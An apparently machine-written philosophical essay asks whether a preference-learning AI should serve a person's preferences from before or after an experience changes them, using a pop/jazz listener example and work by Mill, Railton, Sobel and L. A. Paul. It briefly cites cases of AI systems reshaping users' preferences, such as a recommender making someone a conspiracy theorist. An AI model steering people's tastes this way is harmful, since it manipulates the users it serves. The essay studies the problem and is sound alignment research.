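# Pre-exposure and post-exposure preferences: whose preferences should a value learner serve?

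## The question and a worked example

Pre-exposure preferences are a person's ranking of some options before she has experienced one of them. Post-exposure preferences are her ranking of the same options afterwards. When the two differ, anyone who chose for her has to say which ranking the choice was meant to serve. Philosophers and economists argued about this long before computers, over pleasures, marriages and places to live. It has become a practical matter with value learners, which are systems that infer what a person wants from her choices, ratings or statements, and act on what they infer. Examples include music recommenders and chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers. Such a system can offer a person something she has never tried, and trying it can change what she wants.

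### How a value learner infers preferences

Most value learners rely on revealed preference, the idea from economics that a person's choices show what she prefers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find this idea in several families of methods. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that a person's observed behaviour would roughly maximise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs and engineers fit a reward function to the comparisons. Recommender systems mostly use engagement data, such as clicks and viewing time, on the assumption that people engage most with what they find most rewarding.

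People are not perfectly consistent, so these methods allow for noise. The usual model in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, E[U(c)] is the utility she expects from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

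A listener who knows only pop rates pop 6 and jazz 3. If we treat the ratings as utilities and set β to 1, then when offered one track of each, she picks pop with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e³), or about 95 per cent. A value learner runs the calculation backwards: from 95 pop choices in 100, it infers only that β times the gap between the two utilities is about 3. Ratings of 16 and 13 would produce the same choices, and so would a gap of 6 with a β of 0.5. So would a listener who preferred jazz by 3 points but usually chose against her own preference (a β of −1). Designers exclude such hypotheses by assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a bias towards simpler models of the person does not exclude them.

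### Options she has never tried

Her 3 for jazz rests on weaker evidence than her 6 for pop. She has heard pop for years, but her jazz score is a guess based on album covers and other people's opinions. The choice data don't show the difference, since a skipped jazz track looks the same whether she dislikes jazz or only expects to. Having jazz in the catalogue helps little, because it gives her access but not exposure. Exposure means actually hearing jazz, and at the odds above she accepts about one jazz offer in twenty. A system that only makes offers will collect little data on jazz, most of it refusals.

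There is some reason to think that such guesses err in one direction. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) models people who learn their tastes by consuming. To sample something new, they must give up the chance to enjoy something they already know, so they never learn some of their tastes. Their choices eventually settle, but can settle on something other than what they would like best, and Delaney and colleagues expect pessimism about untried goods to grow with time. The intuition is that someone who overrates jazz tries it and finds out, while someone who underrates it may never try it. In the online experiment of *Preference discovery* (2025), subjects chose among made-up goods whose utilities the experimenters had fixed. They learned most but not all of their preferences, and sampled fewer new goods as the rounds went on. The fixed utilities gave subjects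 a right answer to discover, but the listener may not have one.

A recommender can widen this gap in its own evidence. It plays what it predicts she will like, records her responses and fits its next estimate to them. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, describe a simulation by Chaney and colleagues in which such feedback loops made users' behaviour more alike. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, add that firms and platforms often design the order and mix in which consumers meet new goods, so what she learns about herself depends partly on how somebody else arranged the playlist.

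Playing her some jazz to see whether she likes it may change the preference that the system is trying to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects psychological evidence that people form many of their preferences as they act on them. After a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most commonly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Her vague 3 for jazz, which she has hardly heard, is a very weak preference.

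### The listener after a month of jazz

Suppose that after the system plays her jazz for a month, she would rate pop 4 and jazz 8. Without that month, she would still rate pop 6 and jazz 3. For simplicity, assume that each score is her rating of a year spent listening mostly to that music, and that she will spend the coming year on jazz if the system plays her the month of jazz and on pop if it doesn't.

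If the system leaves her alone and later asks whether she is glad, she compares 6 with 3 and answers yes. If it exposes her and then asks, she compares 8 with 4 and again answers yes. This is mutual endorsement, meaning that she prefers whichever path she has taken. A designer could not use a follow-up survey to choose between the policies, because it would show full approval for either one, and both results could be predicted before playing her any music.

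The Boltzmann model recovers a gap of 3 in favour of pop without the month and a gap of 4 in favour of jazz after it, but it does not fix the levels of the scores. The choice data therefore don't support comparing her score of 8 on one path with her score of 6 on the other to conclude that jazz is better. Jazz may have made her happier, or it may have made her score more generously. Evidence about her mood might decide between those explanations, but a system that acts on her mood is serving her happiness rather than her preferences, which needs a separate argument.

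*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes two people whose preferences change under an AI system's influence. Bob wants a system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once it has made him a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to show them. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once exercise has energised her, she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. We probably side with the earlier Bob and, less certainly, with the later Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the ratings and how they change cannot favour both the earlier Bob and the later Diana.

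Suppose the listener's scores were the same, but she had always wanted improvisation and rhythmic surprise from music and had thought jazz meant the soft saxophone in hotel lobbies. The month of exposure corrects that mistake, and her pop score drops from 6 to 4 because she rates music relative to the best she knows. What she values in music has not changed, so this is learning, and exposure is easy to justify because she would have asked for jazz had she known what it was. In the original story, she had a fair idea of how jazz sounded and did not care for it, and she came to like it over the month. That is taste change, because she had no mistaken belief about jazz to correct.

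The other variation needs different numbers. Left with pop, she rates pop 3 and jazz 6 and feels that she is missing something. After the month she rates pop 8 and jazz 4, and with a year of jazz ahead of her she wishes the system had left her alone. This is mutual regret, and the survey now records a complaint whatever the system does. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of this type from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. The listener's regret after the month depends on her being stuck with jazz, because she would have little to regret if she could go straight back to pop.

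| Case | Left alone | After the month | If asked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual endorsement | pop 6, jazz 3 | pop 4, jazz 8 | approves of either path |
| Misinformed about jazz | pop 6, jazz 3, by mistake | pop 4, jazz 8 | approves of either path, but one approval rests on an error |
| Mutual regret | pop 3, jazz 6 | pop 8, jazz 4 | regrets either path |

### Why the record cannot separate learning from taste change

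The first two rows of the table produce the same log of plays. In both, she picks pop about 95% of the time before the month and jazz about 98% of the time after it. The follow-up answers also match.

Econometricians face a related problem when they follow the same people over time. According to *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026), a choice can persist because earlier choices alter later ones, because passing influences last for several periods, or because the chooser is gradually becoming a different type of person. An analyst could mistake any of these for a fixed taste. To test whether one stable type produced the record of choices, the analyst can reshuffle the periods in which conditions were the same. The probability of the record should not change. If it does, the model of a stable type is wrong, but the test does not show which of the three processes is at work.

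Richer data would help. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) models a person whose tastes and beliefs both vary, and an analyst who sees her choices among acts with uncertain results and how the world then turned out. For the listener, this might mean having her bet on what the next jazz record will sound like, separately from asking whether she wants to hear it. Ordinary listening logs contain no such bets. One could also describe jazz to her accurately before she hears it and see whether her score changes, but a description may leave out what only hearing conveys. Some experiences, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative, also teach a person something and change her core preferences at the same time.

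Porcaro and colleagues ran the study closest to the example. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little electronic music, and gave them a three-minute mix of it every weekday for four weeks in the middle of a twelve-week study. Openness to the genre rose slightly straight after the four weeks, but a month later the rise was no longer statistically significant. Everyone heard electronic music, either a wide range of styles or only trance, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison. Some of the change was plainly in people's beliefs. In the group that heard many styles, 79 per cent at first disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments, and about half disagreed afterwards. The rise in openness could come from such discoveries, from a new taste or from both. It is also far smaller than the listener's jump from 3 to 8, which was made up to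 illustrate the question. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), a streaming study, adds a further reason for caution. It found no substantial difference in how stable music preferences were between people with more and less interest in unfamiliar music.

The cause of the change determines what the later rating is evidence of. If the listener learned something, the jazz rating of 8 is a better estimate of what they wanted all along, and a value learner should update. If their taste changed, the 8 accurately reports a new want, and the old rating was accurate too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that when moral judgements shift over time, which of them an AI system should follow depends on why they shifted. Current methods are poorly suited to identifying the cause. Carroll and colleagues point out that reward learning does not separate beliefs, moods and biases from preferences,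 and that even a system that modelled beliefs separately would need someone to decide whose beliefs should count. An old view in economics holds that basic tastes never change and only information and circumstances do. If this were right, the disagreement between the two listeners would always result from someone's error or a difference in their situations.

### The candidate answers

If tastes do change, there are six main proposals for whose preferences should decide. Applied to the original listener, they come out as follows.

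- Serve the earlier self, who wants to stay with pop.
- Serve the later self, meaning the one who has been through the month, who wants jazz.
- Give each self some weight and choose the path with the higher weighted score.
- Defer to a judge who knows both options, which the listener herself does only after the month.
- Follow natural drift, the preferences she would have come to have without the system, which here remain 6 and 3.
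- Do only what every self accepts, which rules out the month because the earlier listener objects.

If the later self has weight w and the earlier self 1 − w, the jazz path scores 3(1 − w) + 8w and the pop path 6(1 − w) + 4w. Jazz scores higher once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. This calculation assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which the choice data could not establish. But a designer who skips the calculation still gives weights to the two selves. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes, a system that learns only from past preferences puts all the weight on past selves and none on future ones.

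Three of the six proposals keep the listener on pop. This isn't neutral, because a recommender that never plays jazz is still choosing what she hears. On Delaney and colleagues' model, her doubts about jazz would tend to harden while she isn't hearing it. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. In the experiments of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, stronger anchoring to historical preferences lowered the population's utility, but such a result depends on how one scores utility when preferences change, which is the point in dispute.

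It is still reasonable to think that changing a person takes more justification than leaving her as she is. But this is a claim about what a system may do to people, and her ratings can't establish it. It also requires a definition of leaving her alone. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of inaction and admit that such a policy is hard to define in practice. For a music player, inaction could mean silence, the current charts or a random draw from the catalogue, and a month of any of these might change the listener's tastes.

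## Mill's proposal to ask people who have tried both options

The best argument for siding with the later listener is that she knows more. She has years of pop behind her and a month of jazz, whereas the listener whom the system left alone is comparing pop with a guess. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had said that only swine would treat pleasure as the goal of life. He replied that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, and that people who have experienced both can tell us which. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

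1. A person who has had only one of two pleasures is in no position to compare them. The pig may disagree with Socrates, but only Socrates knows both sides.
2. People who have had both can compare them, and there is nobody better to ask. Mill thinks this is true even of quantity, since only someone who has felt two pains can say which was sharper.
3. If all or almost all of these people decidedly prefer one pleasure, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that pleasure is the more desirable.
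4. If they would keep it at the price of more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is better in kind.
5. If they disagree, the majority's judgement is final.

Mill also claimed that people who have tried both options prefer lives that use their higher faculties, but one can doubt this and still accept his test.

Mill's test breaks the tie in the follow-up survey. The listener approves of whichever path she took, but Mill would count her approval only if she had the month of jazz, because only then has she heard both kinds of music. He would not count her log of plays, because he says people often choose the nearer pleasure out of weakness, even when they know it is less valuable. The test relies on considered verdicts, which most value learners don't collect.

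Mill's fifth step is hard to apply to music. People who know both pop and jazz disagree about which is better, and if 60 in 100 preferred jazz, that would be a poor reason to steer this listener toward it. Mill was ranking pleasures in general, but a designer can learn about this listener from a panel of experienced strangers only to the extent that she resembles them.

The judge also has to be fair to the option she no longer prefers. After the month, the listener rates a year of pop at 4, but that rating reflects how pop would sound to her now. To compare the two years as she would have lived them, she has to set her 8 for jazz against her old 6 for pop, and remember how good a 6 felt. If anyone can tell whether a point meant the same before and after, she can. But people who have gone off something may not be reliable about how much they used to enjoy it.

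Finally, the experience has to inform the judge without spoiling her judgement. Mill acknowledges that many people who love noble things when young sink into indolence as they age, even though they have tried both the higher and the lower pleasures. He answers that they had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, which dies easily from lack of use, before they turned to the lower ones. A competent judge must therefore remain equally susceptible to both. This concedes that the later self is sometimes the wrong one to ask. The test would also be circular if the only sign that someone had lost the capacity were that she no longer preferred the higher pleasure, because then no verdict could count against Mill.

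### From experienced judges to a better-informed self

Later philosophers dropped the panel and asked what the person herself would want if she knew enough. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt relied on a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes a person who repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could affect her desires. She draws on the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and nobody tells her what to value. Brandt counts as good whatever she would desire afterwards. In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin stressed the object of desire, counting the desires people would have if they appreciated the true nature of what they wanted.

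Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples to show that actual desires aren't enough. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Someone else has never tasted pineapple but would love it. The informed-self approach handles both cases without appealing to other people's tastes, so it avoids the problem with Mill's majority. It also ties a person's good to her own motivations. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds this link undeniably attractive, since it is hard to see why she should care about a good that had nothing to do with her motivations.

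Peter Railton added a refinement in a 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003). He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and calls the result A+. On Railton's account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains this wording as an attempt to avoid a known mistake, in which the imagined improvement changes the facts that made something good. For example, a traveller who knew everything would have no use for a guidebook, but the actual traveller may still need one.

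Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts. These facts include Lonnie's current tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so the account can give weight to a taste for jazz that the listener doesn't have yet.

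The essay also contains a separate argument for trusting later preferences. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, drinks several bottles and wakes up much better. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he hasn't worked out why. Railton thinks that such trial and error generally brings people's wants closer to their interests, and that people should therefore know their interests better as they gain experience. The argument requires only that bad results put people off, not that people are good judges. Railton concedes that the process is unreliable, because people can live a normal life without noticing some of their most basic interests, and a culture can instil wants that conflict with those interests.

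Suppose we now ask Listener-Plus about the month of jazz. If the actual listener wrongly thinks all jazz sounds like hotel-lobby saxophone, Listener-Plus wants her to try it. In the original story, though, the listener has made no mistake to correct. Listener-Plus knows everything about both years, including how she would rate them on either path, but still needs some preference of her own to choose between them.

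### Objections to the informed self

Velleman objects that there is no single way to picture a fact vividly. One could tell the listener that jazz players invent much of the music as they go, or that she won't be able to hum it afterwards. Both may be true, but one makes her more inclined to listen and the other less. So what she would want after vivid reflection depends on who wrote the description.

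Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable because no one could acquire the information it requires. Descriptions of the options aren't enough, because an experience can make us appreciate facts we already knew. Before the experience, we were "dead to the import that we now find in them" (Sobel, quoted in Villiger 2024, *Transformative Experience*). The informed self therefore has to live through the options. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's outline of the argument on the forum LessWrong, sets out the two ways Sobel considers for doing this.

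She might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then her memory of one life would change how she experiences the next. Pop sounds different after a year of jazz than it does to someone who knows nothing else. The order can also change which option someone prefers. Imagine a second listener who grew up on jazz, gets a month of pop and comes to prefer pop. She and the first listener have tried both, and each prefers whichever came second.

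Alternatively, she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then judge each life without influence from the others, but the life she was judging would have shaped her judgment. Her verdicts may conflict, and she would need some way to decide between them when her memories return. Murphy (1999) quotes a more general form of Sobel's worry, that we value things as we do partly because of limits that full information would remove. For example, someone who had heard all the music in the world might be unable to love one band the way a fourteen-year-old does.

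Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) makes two further points, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. One is a doubt about whether such an advisor could exist. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means developing some sensibilities or stifling them. To appreciate both lives fully, the advisor would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer either.

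The other point is that the advisor's wishes may have no authority over the person she advises. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to know what this is like for them, and an empathetic advisor will want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy herself, it is unclear why she should care what this other person wants. Rosati compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. Villiger counts Sobel and Rosati as forerunners of L. A. Paul, who later argued that experiences of this sort defeat ordinary rational choice.

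### Which objection survives

Several writers give decent replies to doubts that the advisor could exist. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems. He adds that the argument applies to *full* information, not to a more modest standard such as everything the person is capable of knowing. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument depends on a judge who never errs, a stricter standard than anyone applies to other moral theories. In one of the replies Gwern collects, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that the judge has to take up the viewpoint of each life.

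These replies are probably enough for the listener. She only has to compare two kinds of music, not every possible life, and people make such comparisons all the time, if imperfectly. A designer could reduce the effects of order and wording by varying them across people and treating a verdict that changes with them as no verdict. A commenter on Gwern's post similarly suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, we should call the two lives incomparable. That seems honest, but it leaves the system without a ranking in the cases where it most needs one.

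The objection about authority is harder to meet. Railton asks what A+ would want *for A*, which rules out advice that suits only A+. But A+ bases that wish on his own concerns, which A may not share. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a 1997 thesis by Beaulieu, argues in reply that a person's ideals are part of her motivations too. If she already wishes she had broader tastes, the later verdict is relevant to something she cares about now, but the reply doesn't help if she has no such wish.

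Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits the advisor in another way. The informed self can't reasonably want the actual self to want something that the actual self could not rationally come to want, so her advice can go no further than the information she could reliably convey. If listening to jazz is the only way to learn what is good about it, Listener-Plus can't expect the earlier listener to want a year of it, though she might still advise her to try an album.

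Another question is why anyone should idealise preferences at all. Gwern quotes David Enoch's comparison with a watch, whose batteries we keep charged because it is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in keeping the batteries charged. Similarly, if a person's preferences *make* things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them before consulting them.

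Sobel's pineapple example suggests an answer. Someone who turns down pineapple without having tasted it is responding to a false or empty idea of it. Once she knows what it tastes like, her preference is about the fruit itself. I think this is the best defence available to the informed-self theorist, but it only justifies correcting what a person believes about an option. It gives no reason to prefer the judgement of someone who has come to care about different things. Rosati's authority objection therefore still applies when exposure changes a person's tastes, though it has little force when exposure only teaches her what the option is like.

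### A drug user and a trained musician

A man who has lived both sober and on heroin may now prefer heroin. A woman who once found string quartets dull may, after ten years of training as a violinist, prefer them to the songs she grew up with. Both have tried both options and prefer the one they came to later. Most people would trust her judgment and not his, even though records of their choices would look much alike.

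Mill can easily account for some drug users. A man who takes heroin while wishing he didn't acts from weakness, and his considered judgment is against it. A man who endorses his habit is harder to account for. Mill could say that he has lost the capacity for ordinary pleasures and so no longer qualifies as a judge. That may well be true, and one could check it independently of his preference for heroin by seeing whether he still enjoys food or company. But the violinist may have lost a capacity too. If she now winces at the songs she used to love, she isn't equally susceptible to both kinds of pleasure either.

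Brandt's test of reflection doesn't reliably identify a heroin craving as irrational. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper quotes his rule that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". A craving may survive repeated vivid thoughts about overdoses, and the rule would then count it as rational. Railton's account does better, since A+ would know what heroin does to a body and would presumably want the user to want treatment. Trial and error works badly here, because each dose relieves the misery left by the last one and so rewards the craving. On Railton's account, the damage to the user's health decides the case, and a doctor who had never taken heroin could also report that damage. Health damage would not decide the case of a harmless drug that left people wanting nothing else.

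Separating the two cases requires looking at how the preference changed as well as what the person has tried. Training taught the violinist to hear things in the quartets that were there all along, such as a theme passing from the viola to the cello. She can point to them, and other people can check that she hears them. Her liking depends on them, so she would probably like the music less if she learned that she had been imagining them. The user's craving doesn't depend on any discovery about heroin, and it can persist when he knows that the next dose will be worse than the first.

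This added condition is close to the distinction between learning and taste change, and it has the same difficulty, because most real changes are a mixture of the two. The violinist also spent ten years among people who admired quartets, and some of her liking may come from that. The condition would also reject many harmless tastes that people acquire by repetition, perhaps including a taste for coffee. A designer could instead examine whether the preference arose in an acceptable way, as Jon Elster does, or choose in advance which state of the person has the preferences that count, as the "privileged reward" target does in Carroll and colleagues' formal model. Either approach would let the designer discount the heroin user's verdict, but having tried both options would no longer be what qualifies someone to judge.

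Whether the original listener meets the condition depends on why she came to like jazz during the month. If she came to like it because she began to follow the improvisation, her 8 deserves much of the trust we give the violinist. If it grew on her only because it was always playing, having heard both kinds of music gives her later self no special claim over her earlier self.

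## Choosing to become a vampire: when the experience changes the chooser

Mill's judges have already tried both options, whereas L. A. Paul considers someone who has tried only one and must decide whether to try the other. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. You would gain new powers, give up sunlight and live on blood. You have toured castles in Romania and talked to Dracula's followers, who think the choice is easy. A friend who was once disgusted by the idea of drinking blood has become a vampire. He says that you can't understand its value until you are one, but he knows you well and is sure you will be happy.

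In *The Transformative Experience*, an earlier talk to scientists, Paul (2014) made the vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, so that the choice would not depend on morality. She thinks many real choices have the same structure. For example, a deaf man who has built his life around the Deaf community may have to decide whether to get a cochlear implant. Her main example is having a first child.

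### What the experience teaches and what it changes

Paul says an experience can transform someone in two ways. An epistemically transformative experience teaches her what something is like when she could not have learned it any other way. Tasting durian, a pungent Asian fruit, is an example. People compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer, but a newcomer can't tell from that whether she will like it. A personally transformative experience changes her core preferences or her idea of who she is.

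Either can happen without the other. Tasting durian leaves most people much as they were. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) mentions a pill that scrambles your brain and changes who you are, whatever it feels like to take. Becoming a vampire transforms you in both ways, and Paul thinks that for most people becoming a parent does too. On her account, the discovery usually leads to the change. Parents come to care about different things because they have found out what it is like to hold and look after their own child.

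Her argument about parenthood, in Paul (2015), *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, begins with the standard account of rational choice. For each act a, one works out an expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if one does act a, and V(o) is how good that outcome would be. The rational act is the one with the highest sum of P(o | a) × V(o) across its possible outcomes, and rough estimates are enough. Paul considers a woman who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her, as guides for prospective parents advise.

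This woman wants to evaluate an experience, including the feelings and desires that come with it. Paul argues that having a child is unlike anything she has done, so she can't know what it will be like. She therefore can't know whether it will bring her joy or despair, or how intense either would be. Without even a rough V(o) for the outcome she cares about most, she can't calculate the total. Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. Maximin, for example, requires no probabilities, but she would still need values to find the act whose worst outcome is least bad. If she guessed a value and turned out to be right, Paul would call that luck. The argument applies equally to a woman who rejects motherhood because she pictures herself miserable.

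Even if someone could supply the missing values, another problem would remain. Paul imagines a woman who loves her child-free life but who, according to all the research, would rate parenthood far higher once she had a child. If she ought to maximise her utility, it seems she should have the child and replace her present self with one whose preferences she doesn't share. If she ought to respect the preferences she has, she should stay as she is. The formula contains a single V, but she has one now and would have another after having a child, and her choice determines which one she ends up with. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, raise the same question about people trying to do the most good, who might go only by the preferences they have beforehand or partly defer to the ones they expect to acquire.

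The jazz listener faces a small version of this problem. Paul thinks low-stakes new experiences are easy to choose because you can move on if you don't like them. Being able to move on protects the listener if she hates the month of jazz, but it gives her earlier self much less protection if the month changes her tastes, because afterwards she won't want to go back to pop.

### A test that both policies pass

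Policymakers face the same difficulty when they choose for other people. They often defend a nudge, such as a default pension plan that people can leave, by claiming that it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein examined this test in working papers from 2019 onwards and in a law review article, *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025). They explain that the test is appealing because it treats the chooser's own judgement as authoritative, in keeping with the liberal tradition, and because it promotes her welfare insofar as she is uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made her better off. But if an experience changes people, they may be happy whichever way the choice goes, and then the test has no unique answer. The test doesn't specify whether policymakers should use people's judgement from before or after the change.

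The same thing can happen without any great transformation. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of a woman whose default health plan is Bronze, which is cheap and covers less. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world her default is the expensive Gold plan, and there she prefers Gold. Neither plan has given her a new kind of experience or altered her core values. The test fails because she endorses whichever plan she has, and a default can be enough to cause that. Parenthood is a harder case because a parent's later preference is clearly more than inertia.

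Testimony from people who have already changed may not break the tie. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019) answers the psychologist Paul Bloom, who had written a dialogue with a vampire about how far to trust such people. Paul agrees that we should listen to them. We may even need to give their reports extra credence when their experiences are very unlike ours, because we are so bad at imagining those experiences. But if you tell a man born blind that green will be his favourite colour, he still won't know what green looks like. More importantly, if the bite itself makes vampires enjoy being vampires, their reports of enjoyment don't show that a human should want to be bitten. Paul asks us to suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards, and nobody would think that a good reason to have one.

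The lobotomy comparison shows that being content afterwards isn't enough, but it doesn't discredit all testimony from people who have changed. A lobotomy can damage someone's ability to judge her own life, and doctors can detect the damage without asking whether she is pleased. Most parents keep that ability, so their reports are better evidence. There is still some reason to discount them. After Paul's 2014 talk, Molly Crockett wondered whether people's tendency to value what they have chosen makes up for having to make choices they can't evaluate in advance. Kanwal and Tran also describe this tendency. If parents share it, some of the satisfaction they report would have followed the opposite choice too.

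Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfare might settle what approval can't, in which case a policymaker would ask which path makes people's lives go better. They warn that this raises serious questions about incommensurability, because two lives may contain goods with no common measure. The research on parents that Paul reviewed in 2015 illustrates the difficulty. On many measures, parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average, though their highs seemed higher and their lows lower. One study found greater life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Ranking the two lives would require deciding how much a high is worth against a low, and survey averages don't settle that.

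Paul doesn't think such figures should decide the matter for an individual. Her example is Sally, who has always believed a child would make her happy. Paul would find it bizarre for Sally to stay childless only because the averages favour it. She also defends people who turn down a happier life to remain who they are, like the Savage in *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy. But Sally can ignore the averages because she is choosing for herself. Someone has to set the default health plan, and because they are choosing for other people, they can't appeal to their own wish to remain who they are. A value learner is in the same position. Where people would approve of either path, it could reasonably use welfare to break the tie, as long as its designers don't present the result as the people's own judgement.

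### Estimating what one will value

Many critics think Paul exaggerates how little a person can know beforehand. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that one can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Their example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe, and it is surely rational to look. They also think new experiences resemble old ones closely enough to support rough estimates. Sharadin (2015) similarly holds that reasonable expectations are enough. For instance, many people without children already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money. Elizabeth Harman adds that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that if the resemblance is close enough,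 this person has already had the transformative experience. This preserves her definition, but it means a first child is transformative for fewer people.

Paul answers the mystery box example by saying that someone who looks inside isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like. She also thinks that an authentic choice has to rest on values the chooser herself has assigned, not on other people's reports. This makes the disagreement fairly narrow. Paul had already allowed that a woman could decide about motherhood rationally from statistics if she set aside her own feelings about it. She claims that people don't ordinarily decide this way and wouldn't want to. Marcus Arvan's survey of the debate, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), cites a study by Reuter and Messerli that counts against this claim, since it found that subjective value plays only a minor role in people's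 decisions.

Zimmerman and Ullman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia also covers, modeled how people might make these estimates. Someone who has never tasted a yellow grape can estimate its taste from the green and red grapes she has eaten, or from other fruit if she has never had a grape. The model shows that reasoning by analogy can support a sensible choice about something new, but extending it from grapes to having children is a large step. Analogy also fails in Paul's most extreme cases, since a man who has never heard anything has no similar sensation to start from. It should work reasonably well for the jazz listener, who has heard drums and saxophones in pop songs for years.

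The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes assigning probabilities to one's own future values. Suppose that of 100 mothers who once resembled the undecided woman, 70 rate motherhood 8 and 30 rate it 2. Her expected rating is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. If she expects to rate a childless life 6, motherhood has a slightly higher expected rating.

These figures have to come from people who are like her in the ways that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains an argument by Sarah Moss with an example in which half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding birth miraculous.

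Even with the right comparison group, the 6.2 measures how much mothers value motherhood. It would be the same whether motherhood satisfied the woman's current preferences or replaced them. Paul objects that Pettigrew's method alienates the woman from her own decision by having her predict her future from other people's data, and that it must use either her present preferences or her future ones. Pettigrew has a rule for weighting the two, but any such rule needs a common scale. The gap is only 0.2, so the result would reverse if mothers scored a little more generously than other women. According to Arvan, the philosopher Briggs argues that this problem comes from preferences shifting and would arise even if the woman knew exactly what to expect. The critics have a good answer to Paul's claim that the values are missing, but better estimates don't settle whether the woman's present or future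 preferences should guide her decision.

### Choosing to find out who one will become

Paul's own solution is that someone who can't know what life as a parent is like can still know whether she wants to find out, and can base her choice on that. If she has a child for this reason, she does it to discover who she will become, and accepts that the discovery may bring suffering as well as joy. If she declines, it is because she wants to keep her current life and self, at least for now, and she doesn't need to claim that she would have been unhappy as a mother. Paul thinks this also answers people who say that the childless don't know what is good for them, because a woman may accept that she would be happier as a parent and still not want to become that person.

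The proposal gives the decision to the earlier self but changes the question to one she can answer. A recommender could similarly ask the jazz listener whether she would like to find out what a month of jazz does to her tastes. To answer properly, she would have to know that the month might change what she likes, and simply offering her a playlist doesn't tell her that.

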